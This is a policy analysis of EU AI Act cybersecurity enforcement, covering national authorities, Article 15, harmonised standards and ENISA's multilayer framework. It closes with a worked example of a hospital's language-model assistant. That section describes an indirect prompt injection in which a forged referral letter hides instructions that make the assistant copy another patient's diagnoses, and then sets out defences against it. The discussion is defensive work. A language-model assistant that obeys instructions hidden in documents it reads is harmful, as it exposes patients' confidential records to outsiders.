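The AI Act required every member state to designate its authorities by 2 August 2025. Each state needs at least one market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems and can impose penalties, and a notifying authority, which designates the bodies that assess AI systems. One market surveillance authority also serves as the single point of contact. States also had to publish contact details by the same date under Article 70 (reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Designation of national competent authorities and single points of contact*).

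Most states missed the deadline. A month later, only seven were on the Commission's official list, according to ECO News' *Portugal is not alone* (2025). In April 2026, the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* listed contact points for eight states, three of them still awaiting final adoption.

By November 2026, 16 states had still not made a final decision on their national authorities, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Ευρώπη* (2026), a Greek article that draws on Politico's reporting. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia had designated no authority, and ten others had made only provisional decisions. That leaves 11 of the 27 member states with an authority formally in place, 15 months after the deadline. The Commission can open infringement procedures against late states, and Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European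 Parliament, has asked it to.

A provisional decision can be quite tentative. Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation* reports that a government memorandum in Romania proposed the telecoms regulator ANCOM. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark had no designated national supervisor in early August. But Denmark was not among the six states without any authority in November.

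*Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) lists 72 bodies in 30 countries, the 27 member states plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Its count looks better than the Commission's because its database includes bodies found in national laws and government decisions that the Commission's list doesn't yet show. The database even names a lead body for Austria and Belgium. It may be more helpful to a company that wants to know whom to call, but the Commission's count is the better guide to which authorities have a final legal mandate.

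About two thirds of the countries in the database divide supervision among several existing regulators. Ireland, for example, designated about 15 authorities (Euronews, 2025). This lets people who know medicine supervise medical AI, but each authority also needs access to someone who understands attacks on models.

### Staff and security expertise

National authorities will supervise most of the systems in ENISA's studies. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission's AI Office oversees providers of general-purpose models, some systems that those providers build on their own models, and AI within very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities oversee everything else, which would normally include the X-ray model, the insurer's fraud model and the electricity forecaster.

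No good public figure exists for how many people the national authorities have for this work. Member states had to report their authorities' money and staff to the Commission by August 2025, but no EU-wide total seems to be available. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a staff number only for the EU-level unit that evaluates advanced models.

The AI Act requires national authorities to have enough permanent staff, with expertise that includes cybersecurity. It is unclear whether they do. The eight contact points on the Commission's list in April 2026 give a rough idea of where the lead bodies come from.

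| Type of body | States |
|---|---|
| Communications regulator | Cyprus, Lithuania, Slovenia (pending) |
| Cybersecurity agency | Italy |
| Data protection authority | Luxembourg (pending) |
| Consumer protection authority | Latvia |
| Specialised AI agency | Spain (pending) |
| Government minister | Ireland |

Of the contact points listed, only Italy's is a cybersecurity agency. The others may employ or borrow security experts, and a contact point doesn't necessarily carry out the inspections. Still, the list suggests that most states chose their lead body for reasons other than cybersecurity expertise.

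The lack of expertise could become a problem once inspections begin. Market surveillance authorities can demand a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, so an inspector could obtain the X-rays and labels used to train a hospital's model. An inspector who specialises in data protection could judge whether the hospital is allowed to keep them, but might not think to have a second radiologist check the labels for poisoning.

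Greece addresses this problem sensibly in a law of July 2026, which puts its data protection authority in the lead and keeps sector regulators responsible for AI in products such as medical devices. A new centre at the telecoms regulator will give all of them technical support and training, according to Mondaq's *Greece Adopts National Law Implementing The EU AI Act*. A sector regulator has 30 days to decide whether a complaint falls within its powers, and the data protection authority can step in if the regulator misses its deadlines. This makes it less likely that two regulators will each leave a complaint about a faulty model to the other.

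Germany's upper house cleared the way in July 2026 for a law that concentrates supervision in the federal network regulator. *KI-MIG*, a statement by the testing companies' association TÜV-Verband, welcomed this and called for the state to build up supervisory capacity quickly.

States still have some time to do that. The rules for most high-risk AI systems apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. But the bans on certain harmful uses of AI and many transparency duties already apply. If a state designates its authority in early 2027, it will have less than a year before the main security duties begin in which to hire people who can test a model.

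## The same requirements in the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act

Article 15 of the AI Act sets the main security duty that national authorities will enforce for high-risk AI systems. It covers most of the threats in ENISA's framework. Unlike the framework, it binds the providers of these systems, and the AI Act requires a conformity assessment and sets fines for violations.

### What Article 15 demands

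The European Commission's *Article 15* page reproduces the text. The table pairs each duty with the framework layer that fits it best.

| Duty | Example in the X-ray practice | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Reach an appropriate level of accuracy and state it in the instructions for use | The instructions give the share of diseased patients the model finds | II |
| Resist errors and faults, for example with a backup plan | Radiologists read X-rays unaided when the server fails | I, with sector knowledge of what a safe fallback is |
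| Reduce feedback loops in systems that keep learning | The practice doesn't train the model on diagnoses that the model influenced | II |
| Withstand unauthorised third parties who exploit weaknesses | The practice patches its remote access gateway | I |
| Address weaknesses specific to AI | A second radiologist relabels a sample of the X-rays | II |
| Fit the measures to the circumstances and risks | The practice accepts downtime but not wrong scores | III, loosely |

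Layer III has the weakest match. Article 15 requires developers to consider their circumstances, but it names no sectors and leaves sector rules to other laws.

Two of these duties go further than ENISA's medical imaging study. Article 15 of the AI Act covers retraining on diagnoses that the model's own score may have influenced, which none of ENISA's 29 controls directly addresses. This duty applies only if a model that the practice retrains from time to time counts as one that "continues to learn".

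The study's test set is also too small to give a precise figure for the accuracy that must be stated. If the model finds 95 of the 100 diseased patients in the set, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. Instructions that state "95%" should also give this range.

Article 15 of the AI Act deals with faults and attacks in separate paragraphs. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) also separates adversarial from non-adversarial causes of wrong outputs. Polemi and Praça, however, count both faults and attacks as threats.

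### The attacks it names

Article 15 lists four kinds of attack, plus "model flaws", which are weaknesses rather than attacks.

| Named in Article 15 | Threat in Layer II | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Poisoning | Fully |
| Model poisoning, through pre-trained components | Poisoning and compromised components | Well, though Layer II says little about downloaded models |
| Adversarial examples or model evasion | Evasion | Fully |
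| Confidentiality attacks | Disclosure | In part, since Layer II omits attackers who only query the model |
| Model flaws | Failure or malfunction | Loosely |

Polemi and Praça identified the right threats a year before the final Act. This did not take much foresight, because they worked from the Commission's proposal and ENISA had described the same attacks in 2021.

A practice would be unwise to assume that the general duty to withstand attacks excludes the radiologist who mislabels X-rays. The duty mentions only "unauthorised third parties", and one could argue that he is not one because he works for the practice and has a valid account. But nobody authorised him to falsify labels, and the later sentence on data poisoning does not limit who the attacker can be.

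Article 15 calls for measures, where appropriate, to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control" each of the five problems. The five verbs could mean the following for the mislabelled X-rays.

| Verb | Possible measure |
|---|---|
| Prevent | No single person can both label an X-ray and approve the label |
| Detect | A second radiologist relabels a random sample |
| Respond | The practice switches the model off and stops retraining |
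| Resolve | The data scientists remove that radiologist's labels and retrain |
| Control | Radiologists record their own reading before they see a score |

Layer II offers almost no guidance on responding to an attack. It recommends cleaning the data and enlarging the training set, but does not cover what to do after someone discovers that the data has been poisoned.

### A duty-holder, an assessment and a penalty

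Polemi and Praça wrote for a dozen kinds of reader but didn't say which of them should do which work. The AI Act places the duties in Article 15 on the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under their own name. A company that sells an X-ray model to a hospital is the model's provider. A medical practice that builds its own model, as in ENISA's study, is both provider and user.

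Some of the risk comes from the provider's suppliers. A provider and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI (hereafter the Omnibus), failing to do so can now lead to a fine. The rule would cover a company that sold the practice a pre-trained network, but it exempts free and open-source components other than general-purpose models. If the network that the practice downloads for free has an open-source licence, the practice has to check it for backdoors without any help from its maker.

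Before a high-risk system goes into use, the provider must assess it or have it assessed. For a medical device, the body that checks the device also checks the AI requirements in one combined procedure. Under the Omnibus, bodies that already assess devices can do this for now if they meet conditions on competence and independence, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Among the uses listed separately in Annex III, only biometric systems may need an outside assessor, so the provider of a system for critical infrastructure, such as electricity, would assess the system itself.

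A provider that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, and the Omnibus extends this to somewhat larger firms. A practice with a turnover of €2 million would therefore pay at most €60,000, though an order to withdraw the model might hurt the practice more. Each member state decides how far it fines public bodies, so a public hospital may face no fine.

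### How the X-ray aid becomes high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk under the AI Act in two ways. The X-ray model qualifies under Article 6(1). The system must be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU laws in Annex I, and that product must need a third-party conformity assessment.

The Medical Devices Regulation is on the list, and software that informs a diagnosis normally needs an outside assessment under it. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* describes the high-risk classification as settled since the political agreement on the Omnibus in May 2026. MedTech Europe, the industry association, had wanted manufacturers to meet the AI requirements through the device rules alone (*AI Act deal lands*, 2026). Industrial AI was exempted after pressure from Germany, but medical devices were not.

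A model that a manufacturer sells to hospitals is therefore high-risk. ENISA's scenario is less clear, because the practice builds the model for itself. The device rules exempt health institutions from outside assessment of many devices that they make and use in-house. If the exemption applies, the model doesn't meet the second condition of Article 6(1), so it isn't high-risk under that provision.

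The argument for still classifying the model as high-risk is that a wrong score harms a patient just as much whoever built it. One could also read the condition as referring to the type of product rather than the individual case. The literal reading seems stronger, since the condition in the text is that the product must undergo the assessment. But the practice would lose the exemption if it passed the model on to another practice.

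The rules for devices could also change again. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where product laws already give at least the same protection as the AI Act, so that it can limit the Act's matching duties, including those in Article 15. The device rules may well be equivalent for general security, but equivalence would be hard to show for poisoned data and altered inputs, because the current guidance on device cybersecurity has no capability that covers either. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would also amend Annex I together with the device rules.

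### Is a demand forecaster a safety component?

The forecaster could become high-risk only through Annex III. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the annex covers AI intended as a safety component in running certain infrastructure, including electricity supply. The classification therefore depends mostly on whether the forecaster is a "safety component", a term the Omnibus redefined in July 2026.

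A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure may endanger them. AI used solely for efficiency, convenience or similar purposes unrelated to safety doesn't qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

The supplier in ENISA's study uses its forecasts for efficiency, to burn less fuel. It can return to its old methods for half a week, and the grid has reserves for forecasting errors. The forecaster therefore doesn't look like a safety component. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls this category in the Commission's draft guidelines a "narrow gateway".

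The opposing argument concerns forecasts that are wrong rather than missing. If the operator has already used most of its reserves to make up for a low forecast when a large power plant fails, it may have to cut off customers, some of whom depend on electric medical equipment. The forecast would then have contributed to the danger, though it wasn't the only cause.

The supplier's system can still count as high-risk under the draft guidelines even if people make the final decision, according to Cuatrecasas, another law firm. Human involvement matters only indirectly, because an alert operations team makes it less likely that a bad forecast will endanger anyone.

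The supplier might also try to rely on the exception in Article 6(3). Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) explains that a system on the Annex III list is exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. This would be hard to show for a system that is listed because its failure endangers people. The supplier would also have to document its reasoning and register the system.

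The answer depends largely on how the supplier uses the forecast.

| Use of the forecast | Likely class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Staff use it to save fuel and have another method available | Probably not high-risk | Its purpose is efficiency, and reserves cover most errors |
| Software starts and stops plants without human approval | Uncertain | Nobody checks a wrong forecast before it takes effect |
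| It guides the reconnection of neighbourhoods after a blackout | Probably high-risk | An error can make the restoration fail |
| It triggers power cuts that protect the rest of the grid | High-risk | Its purpose is to prevent danger |

ENISA's scenario is in the first row. A supplier in that position should write down why it considers the system outside the category, and review that decision whenever it gives the software more control. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI general principles* (2026) can help, but they came out in May of that year, before the new definition became law. They are also not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

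A forecasting system that is not high-risk under the AI Act still has to be secure, and the network code on cybersecurity may cover it regardless of that classification.

### The dates, and what happens to older systems

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules because neither the standards nor the national authorities were ready.

| System | Route | Original date | New date | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
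| X-ray model sold as a medical device | Article 6(1) and Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | An outside body |
| Demand forecaster, if it is a safety component | Article 6(2) and Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | The provider |

The forecaster's provider thus has eight months less to prepare than the X-ray model's, and nobody from outside will check its work in advance.

A system already in use on the date the requirements start to apply to it is exempt until its design changes significantly. If a private practice starts using a bought X-ray model in June 2028, the manufacturer doesn't have to meet Article 15 for that model and may sell more copies of the same design. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, which probably includes models made for many public hospitals.

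The text doesn't settle whether retraining is a significant change. A manufacturer that retrains a network's last layers on new X-rays could argue that the design is the same because the network's structure hasn't changed. But poisoned labels enter the model during retraining. If authorities accept the argument, the manufacturer could keep retraining an old model on new data for years without having to guard against poisoning.

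### Products that also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. Under the adopted text, its main duties apply from 11 December 2027. Some products fall under both this law and the AI Act's high-risk rules.

To avoid double work, the legislators let the same evidence count for both acts. If such a product meets the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, it counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act. This rule was originally only in the Cyber Resilience Act, and the legislators used the Omnibus to copy it into the AI Act so that it would be easier to find.

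The Cyber Resilience Act deals largely with general security, such as access control and updates, but a company can't satisfy Article 15 with Layer I controls alone. Under the Omnibus, the product counts as compliant only "in so far as" the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers the requirements of Article 15. Suppose a software company sells a high-risk forecaster, and its declaration covers only encrypted updates and strong passwords. The company hasn't shown that the forecaster can withstand false weather data. It also still has to meet the duties on accuracy and faults, which the rule doesn't cover.

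The rule does not apply to either of ENISA's study systems as described. The Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices because they have their own rules. It also covers only products on the market, and ENISA's supplier builds its forecaster for its own use. The Cyber Resilience Act would apply to a company that sold the same forecaster to several suppliers.

### How far the JRC supports the layering

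In 2023, the Joint Research Centre (JRC) analysed the cybersecurity requirement in the proposed AI Act. It argued that developers should assess the security of the whole AI system, not just the model, and combine known security practices with AI-specific ones.

This is close to the idea behind Layers I and II. It also fits the X-ray practice, where an attacker can change the score without touching the model.

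ENISA and the JRC reached their similar conclusions only partly independently. They wrote the autonomous driving study together, and Polemi and Praça took definitions from a JRC taxonomy. Both bodies were also preparing for the same law, so their shared sources and purpose made them likely to agree.

The JRC's argument also supports what the layers contain more than it supports separating them. Assessing the whole system means following an attack across every layer it affects, much as Dede and colleagues recommended for cars. The argument doesn't depend on a third layer either.

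### The harmonised standard in late 2026

Article 15 of the AI Act requires "appropriate" security but doesn't define "appropriate". A harmonised standard is meant to supply the detail, but following it gives a presumption of compliance only once the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), the standard for AI cybersecurity, is still a draft. The European standards bodies submitted it for public comment on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after the due date. DIN (2026), the German standards institute, accepted comments until 15 July. The listed publication date is 12 January 2027, which would leave less than 11 months before the first high-risk rules apply. The Commission would also have to cite the standard within that time. The quality management standard, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286* (2026), is further along and had completed its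 formal vote by June.

The draft supports the division between Layers I and II more directly than the JRC does. It covers only AI-specific security and states that conventional requirements for the underlying ICT infrastructure still apply, so an organisation that follows it will need another standard for its servers and networks.

The draft is also far more practical than Layer II. For each of the five problems in Article 15, it has separate clauses on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for it. The provider first identifies its assets, weaknesses, threats and risks, then selects measures and tests them. The testing part covers resistance to poisoning, assumptions about what the attacker knows, events that trigger a new test, and criteria for passing. If the final text provides what these clauses outline, a provider will know which measures to use and how to check them.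 The provider sets priorities through its risk assessment, and the AI Act specifies who is responsible.

A provider may replace a technique that it can't reasonably use, as long as it justifies the alternative in its documentation. This is sensible because no reliable defence exists for some attacks, but an assessor then has to judge whether the justification is good. The clause on generative AI is at most about a page long, which seems short given how quickly those systems are spreading.

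### The gaps that ENISA expected

Three months before releasing the framework, ENISA published a report on standards for AI cybersecurity. The agency's news item *Mind the Gap in Standardisation of Cybersecurity for Artificial Intelligence* and a summary on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge describe the gaps ENISA found. Most have since narrowed, but few have closed.

| Gap in 2023 | Late 2026 |
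|---|---|
| No common vocabulary for AI attacks | The draft standard defines terms and follows the Act's list of attacks |
| Too few metrics and tests that suit machine learning | The draft has a part on testing |
| Little guidance on applying software security standards to AI | The draft leaves conventional security out, though ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025) sets a baseline |
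| Poor traceability of data and AI components | The draft leaves data governance to other standards |
| No standards for the tools and skills of assessors | The Omnibus classifies assessors by type of AI, such as systems that process images |
| A need for sector-specific standards in some cases | The Omnibus tells the Commission to request standards that cover the AI Act and product laws together |
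| Unclear links between the AI Act and other security laws | One declaration can count for both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act |

In the report, published three months before the framework, ENISA recommended developing standards for the people who assess AI. This makes the framework's claim that no new standards were needed even harder to defend. In both texts, ENISA said that organisations needed technical guidance on using existing security standards for AI. In the report, it also wanted each organisation to base its security requirements on an analysis of its own system, with sector standards where necessary. This describes a useful third layer better than the reading lists in Layer III do.

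### Certifying AI

In 2023, ENISA was also examining whether the EU needed a cybersecurity certification scheme for AI. By January 2025, it had preliminary results. In the presentation *AI and Cybersecurity*, ENISA expert Pascu (2025) announced that the agency would publish a feasibility study in the first quarter of that year and then hold a consultation. It is unclear whether ENISA published the study, and no scheme appears to have followed by late 2026.

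The preliminary results favoured having ENISA add AI-specific controls to the EU's existing scheme for ICT products, which uses the Common Criteria, and to the EU's draft scheme for cloud services. The framework also puts AI security on top of general security, but since both ideas come from ENISA, the similarity adds little independent support for this approach. Pascu also listed evaluation standards for machine learning among the prerequisites.

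Retraining is one of the main difficulties for certification. A traditional certificate covers one version of a product, but the electricity supplier retrains its models every week, which produces 52 versions a year. No laboratory could evaluate each of them in time. A workable scheme would probably have to certify the retraining process, including the tests a new version must pass before the supplier uses it.

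## Using the framework: a hospital's language-model assistant

A hypothetical hospital receives 400 referral letters a week from family doctors. Its language-model assistant reads each letter, looks up the patient's record and drafts a reply for a clerk to send. A vendor runs the model on its own servers, and the hospital's IT department connects the assistant to the mailbox and the records. The example and its numbers are not ENISA's. The example shows how much the framework alone would help a hospital secure such an assistant, and how much a newer list of requirements from ETSI, a European standards body, would help.

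### Instructions hidden in a letter

A language model receives the hospital's standing instructions, the letter and the patient's record as one sequence of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish instructions to follow from material to read. In a prompt injection attack, someone puts instructions into text that the model will read, and the model follows them. The attack is direct if the user types the instructions, and indirect if they arrive in a letter, web page or email that somebody else wrote.

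Indirect prompt injection is the greater threat to the hospital because anyone who can send it a letter can try it. Suppose someone forges a referral and adds a line, in white type on a white background, telling the assistant to look up a different patient and copy her diagnoses into the reply. The clerk sees an ordinary letter. If the clerk sends the assistant's draft without reading it closely, the forger learns the diagnoses without having stolen a password, exploited a software flaw or tampered with the training data.

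Polemi and Praça's five AI threats don't include this attack. Evasion comes closest, but it depends on finding small changes to an input, and the forger only has to write a sentence. Disclosure describes the result but not how it happens, since they limit it to leaks about the model itself. Their short list of weaknesses fits better because it includes poor management of access rights and "poor control over which information is retrieved by the model", though the second phrase could mean either what the model looks up or what outsiders can get out of it.

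The omission is understandable because the framework came out about six months after ChatGPT, when few hospitals had such assistants. But language models were within its scope, since Polemi and Praça list natural language processing as a type of AI and chatbots as a use of AI in telecoms.

### The hospital goes through the three layers

The hospital starts Layer I with the six-block pyramid. The last block covers outside people and companies that interact with the system, so the hospital lists the vendor and the referring doctors. Polemi and Praça include "masquerading of identity" among the adversarial threats, and the forged letter fits that description. Layer I therefore covers how the letter enters the system, but not its effect on the model.

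To find controls, the hospital has to consult one of the lists that Layer I cites. It chooses the CIS Controls, which cover access rights and logs, and works out three measures for the assistant.

- Least privilege means that an account can do only what its task requires. The IT department had given the assistant an account that could read all 300,000 patient records. Now ordinary software reads the patient number in the letter and opens that one record. The assistant can't change records or send mail.
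- Logging means that the system records which letter led to which look-up. An alarm goes off if the assistant asks for a patient whom the letter doesn't name.
- Separation keeps the program that reads strangers' text away from the program that can reach the records. The first program fills in a form with the patient number and a reason for referral from a fixed list, and only the form goes further. A hidden sentence has no box to travel in.

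The hospital can test these measures with 50 fake letters and a copy of the system filled with invented patient records. The test succeeds if the system blocks every attempt by the model to open a second record. Polemi and Praça don't suggest such a test or say which department should carry out the measures.

Layer II gives the hospital a list of AI assets, but the list leaves out the assistant's standing instructions and the permissions it has on other systems, both of which matter here. Its most relevant control is a tool that detects manipulated inputs. The hospital could adapt this idea and scan letters for invisible text. Suppose the scanner catches 90% of hidden instructions and the forger sends 20 letters, each with the same independent chance of getting through:

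chance that at least one gets through = 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

If the clerk also notices four in five of the remaining bad drafts, each letter has a 2% chance of success, and the chance that at least one of 20 letters succeeds falls to about 33%. That is still far too high for medical records. A real forger would also learn from each failure, so later letters would be more likely to succeed.

Layer II is more useful on testing. Polemi and Praça report ETSI's advice to test an AI component both on its own and together with the systems around it. Testing them together is essential for the assistant, because a test of the model alone can't show whether a bad answer opens the wrong record. Polemi and Praça also refer readers to MITRE ATLAS, the public collection of attack techniques, where a hospital could now learn about prompt injection.

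The health documents in Layer III add one useful measure, pseudonymisation. ENISA's 2022 report on the subject could help the hospital replace names with codes before any text goes to the vendor, which limits what leaks if someone breaks into the vendor's servers. Replacing names doesn't stop the forger, because the hospital restores the real names before the clerk sends the reply. The hospital must work out the clinical questions itself, such as who decides how urgent a referral is and what staff do when the assistant is off.

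| | Layer I | Layer II | Layer III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control named in the text | None in detail | Detection of manipulated inputs, access control | None for this system |
| Who should act | Operators in general | Not stated | Not stated |
| Order | First | After Layer I | Last |
| How to check | Certification of products such as the server | Test the whole system, with no pass mark | Not stated |
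| Fetched from elsewhere | Least privilege, logging and separation | The description of prompt injection | Pseudonymisation |

### What ordinary security can and can't stop

The best defences in this example are ordinary security measures. One successful letter could have exposed any of 300,000 records before the hospital restricted the account's access, but now it can expose only the record of the patient it names, whatever the hidden text says. The limit also works against attacks that nobody has thought of yet, because the software that opens records enforces it regardless of the model's output.

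This is good evidence for putting general security first. In July 2026, ENISA likewise advised service providers to combine logging and access controls with "runtime AI guards", software that checks a model while it is in use.

Least privilege limits the damage from an attack but does not prevent it. The assistant still needs to read one record and draft one reply, and a forger can do harm with that access alone. For example, a man could forge a referral that names his former wife and gives his own address for the reply. The assistant would open her record, which is the correct one for that letter, and draft a reply addressed to him. To prevent this, the hospital should take the reply address from its directory of registered practices, not from the letter.

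Permissions also can't protect the content of a draft. If the assistant reads the free text of a letter, an instruction hidden there could make it summarise an urgent case as routine. No account would exceed its rights, and the log would look normal. The fixed form makes this harder but doesn't rule it out, because the model still chooses the reason for referral from the list. A nurse who decides on urgency should therefore read the original letter before seeing the assistant's version.

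Relying on Layer I has a further difficulty. In an ordinary review of access rights, the reviewer checks whether an account needs the data it can reach. The assistant handles letters about any patient, so the reviewer might well approve access to all the records. Only someone who knows about prompt injection will see that anyone who writes a letter can use the assistant's access by putting instructions in it. The hospital therefore has to learn about this attack first and then review its accounts' access again.

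Polemi and Praça's sequence of layers has no step for returning to an earlier layer. They write that machine learning requires analysing threats in relation to the other blocks of the infrastructure, which the assistant needs, but they don't show how to do it. The layering gives the hospital the correct starting point, but a team that finished Layer I and never returned to it could leave the dangerous account in place.

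### ETSI's baseline requirements

In April 2025, ETSI published baseline security requirements for AI as a technical specification, TS 104 223. In December, it adopted an updated version as a European Standard, EN 304 223, under the same title, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). National standards bodies approved it, according to Digital Watch's *New ETSI standard defines cybersecurity rules for AI systems*. The standard builds on a British government code of practice and on guidelines by the British and US cybersecurity agencies, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*.

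The standard is voluntary. The catalogue entry from EVS, the Estonian standards body, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), doesn't link the standard to any EU directive or regulation, so it doesn't serve as a harmonised standard under the AI Act.

ETSI divides the life of an AI system into five phases and sets out 13 principles containing 72 provisions. Provisions with the word "shall" are required for conformance, and those with only "should" are recommendations.

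| Phase | Principles | Provisions | Required | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 4 | 26 | 18 | 8 |
| Development | 5 | 31 | 22 | 9 |
| Deployment | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Maintenance | 2 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| End of life | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 13 | 72 | 49 | 23 |

ETSI also defines five roles and assigns duties to them.

- Developers create or adapt a model or system. The vendor is one, and so is the hospital, because its IT department built the assistant around the vendor's model.
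- System Operators deploy and maintain a system. This is the hospital.
- Data Custodians control the data and the permissions to use it. This is the hospital again, for the patient records.
- End-users work with the system. These are the clerks.
- Affected Entities are meant to cover people such as the patients. ETSI defines them as people who are "not directly affected" by AI systems, which looks like a drafting error.

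These roles clarify what the hospital can demand of the vendor. They are less helpful inside the hospital, which holds three of the five roles. ETSI doesn't say whether the IT department, the records office or the clinic should act, so the hospital must name someone for each duty.

### The same attack under ETSI's provisions

ETSI's introduction lists indirect prompt injection among the risks of AI, so a hospital that reads it will at least know the attack exists. None of the 72 provisions mentions it. The provision on analysing threats gives only other examples, namely data poisoning and two attacks on the privacy of training data. But several provisions apply well to the forged letter.

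| Measure for the assistant | ETSI's provision | Who must act | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open only the record the letter names | Grant permissions on other systems only as the function requires, and assess their risk | Developers and System Operators | Required |
| Turn off functions the assistant doesn't need, such as reading images | Manage the risks of superfluous functions | Developers | Required |
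| Scan letters for hidden text | Check and clean data and inputs | Developers, Data Custodians and System Operators | Required |
| Have a clerk approve each reply | Make human oversight possible | Developers or System Operators | Recommended |
| Send fake letters before the launch | Test before deployment | System Operators, with help from Developers | Required |
| Hire an outside tester | Use independent security testers | Developers and System Operators | Recommended |
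| Record every look-up | Log system and user actions | System Operators | Required |
| Investigate odd look-ups | Analyse the logs | System Operators | Recommended |

The first provision in the table is the most important because it calls for the control that did most to limit the forger. The hospital had to work this control out from a general list under the framework, but the provision states it specifically for AI systems.

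Another provision requires Developers to tell System Operators about threats that the Developers can't resolve. System Operators must then tell End-users. Prompt injection is such a threat, because a vendor can make a model less likely to follow hidden instructions but can't guarantee that it never will. The vendor would have to tell the hospital this before the hospital relied on the model, and the hospital would have to warn its clerks that a draft may contain something a stranger put there.

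The standard is weakest on what happens after launch. An operator must keep logs but need not read them, so it could conform to the standard while nobody noticed that the assistant had opened the wrong records. ENISA's 2026 warning about logs that nobody acts on applies here. The provision on checking inputs is also oddly worded. It applies "when designing the model", so a hospital that bought its model could argue that it is exempt, even though the checks have to run on every letter.

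Like Polemi and Praça, ETSI sends readers to other documents for detail, but ETSI's documents all belong to one series. Its *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) has a separate section of examples for each of the 72 provisions, so a hospital that doesn't understand the rule on permissions can look it up by its number. Another document in the series covers assessing whether a system conforms. The standard is free and 16 pages long.

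| | ENISA's framework, 2023 | ETSI's standard, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Not mentioned | In the introduction, but in no provision |
| Which control | Mostly in other bodies' lists | Limited permissions, input checks, tests and logs |
| In what order | General security, AI, sector | By phase, with requirements distinct from recommendations |
| Who is responsible | Not stated | Developers, operators or data custodians, but no departments |
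| How to check | Explains why testing AI is hard | Tests before launch, with the method in a separate document |
| Health care | A reading list | Nothing |
| What the hospital must still add | A control list, a description of the attack, named staff and a test | Named staff, a pass mark and clinical rules |

For this system, ETSI's standard is clearly more helpful, though the comparison is a little unfair because ETSI published it almost two years later and could draw on the framework. Neither document says which measure to take first within a phase or layer. A sensible hospital would restrict the account before connecting the assistant to real records, then set up the alarm and run the fake letters, and leave the scanner until last because it is the easiest control to get around.

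ETSI has no sector layer, though its work programme has included a separate report on AI in telecoms. Cadzow's *Polish presidency AI workshop* describes that report as a proposed item. The standard also doesn't replace Layer I. It requires developers and operators to control access and plan for incidents, but a hospital with neglected servers would still need a general list such as the CIS Controls.

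### Who uses the framework

The best evidence of official uptake is in the same standard, where ETSI cites the framework under four of its 13 principles, those on designing a system for security, managing threats, testing, and monitoring behaviour. This shows that ETSI considered the framework relevant, but not what it took from it, since ETSI cites between seven and 12 works under each of the four principles and doesn't link any of them to a particular provision. It cites the British guidelines under seven principles, and a collection of AI security advice by OWASP under ten.

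ETSI doesn't cite the framework under its principle on securing infrastructure, although Layer I covers that subject. It cites other sources there, and a reader who wants practical advice on servers would gain little from another list of links.

There is little academic evidence of the framework's influence. The framework drew on Polemi's earlier research, including her book on ports and a 2022 paper with Kitty Kioskli on profiling attackers. In an October 2023 talk, Polemi presented the framework alongside a training project that had found demand among 27 European providers for more teaching on AI security. She also mentioned a European standard on AI risk management then in preparation. Her slides don't show that the framework influenced the project or the standard.

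Commercial catalogues of AI frameworks could make ENISA's framework easier to use by turning its text into a checklist of controls for companies. LatticeFlow's catalogue entry, *ENISA / Multilayer Framework*, has a two-sentence description, then "0 Risks" and "0 Controls", although Layer II of the framework includes about 15 controls. LatticeFlow may not have finished the entry, since it also writes that nobody has defined an evaluation "yet".

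None of these documents describes an organisation that used the three layers to secure an AI system, or compares the result with that of another method. Unpublished cases may exist, since a hospital has little reason to publish how it chose its controls. Without a published case, readers can judge the framework's usefulness only from its content and from worked examples like the hospital assistant.

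### What ENISA's advisers asked for

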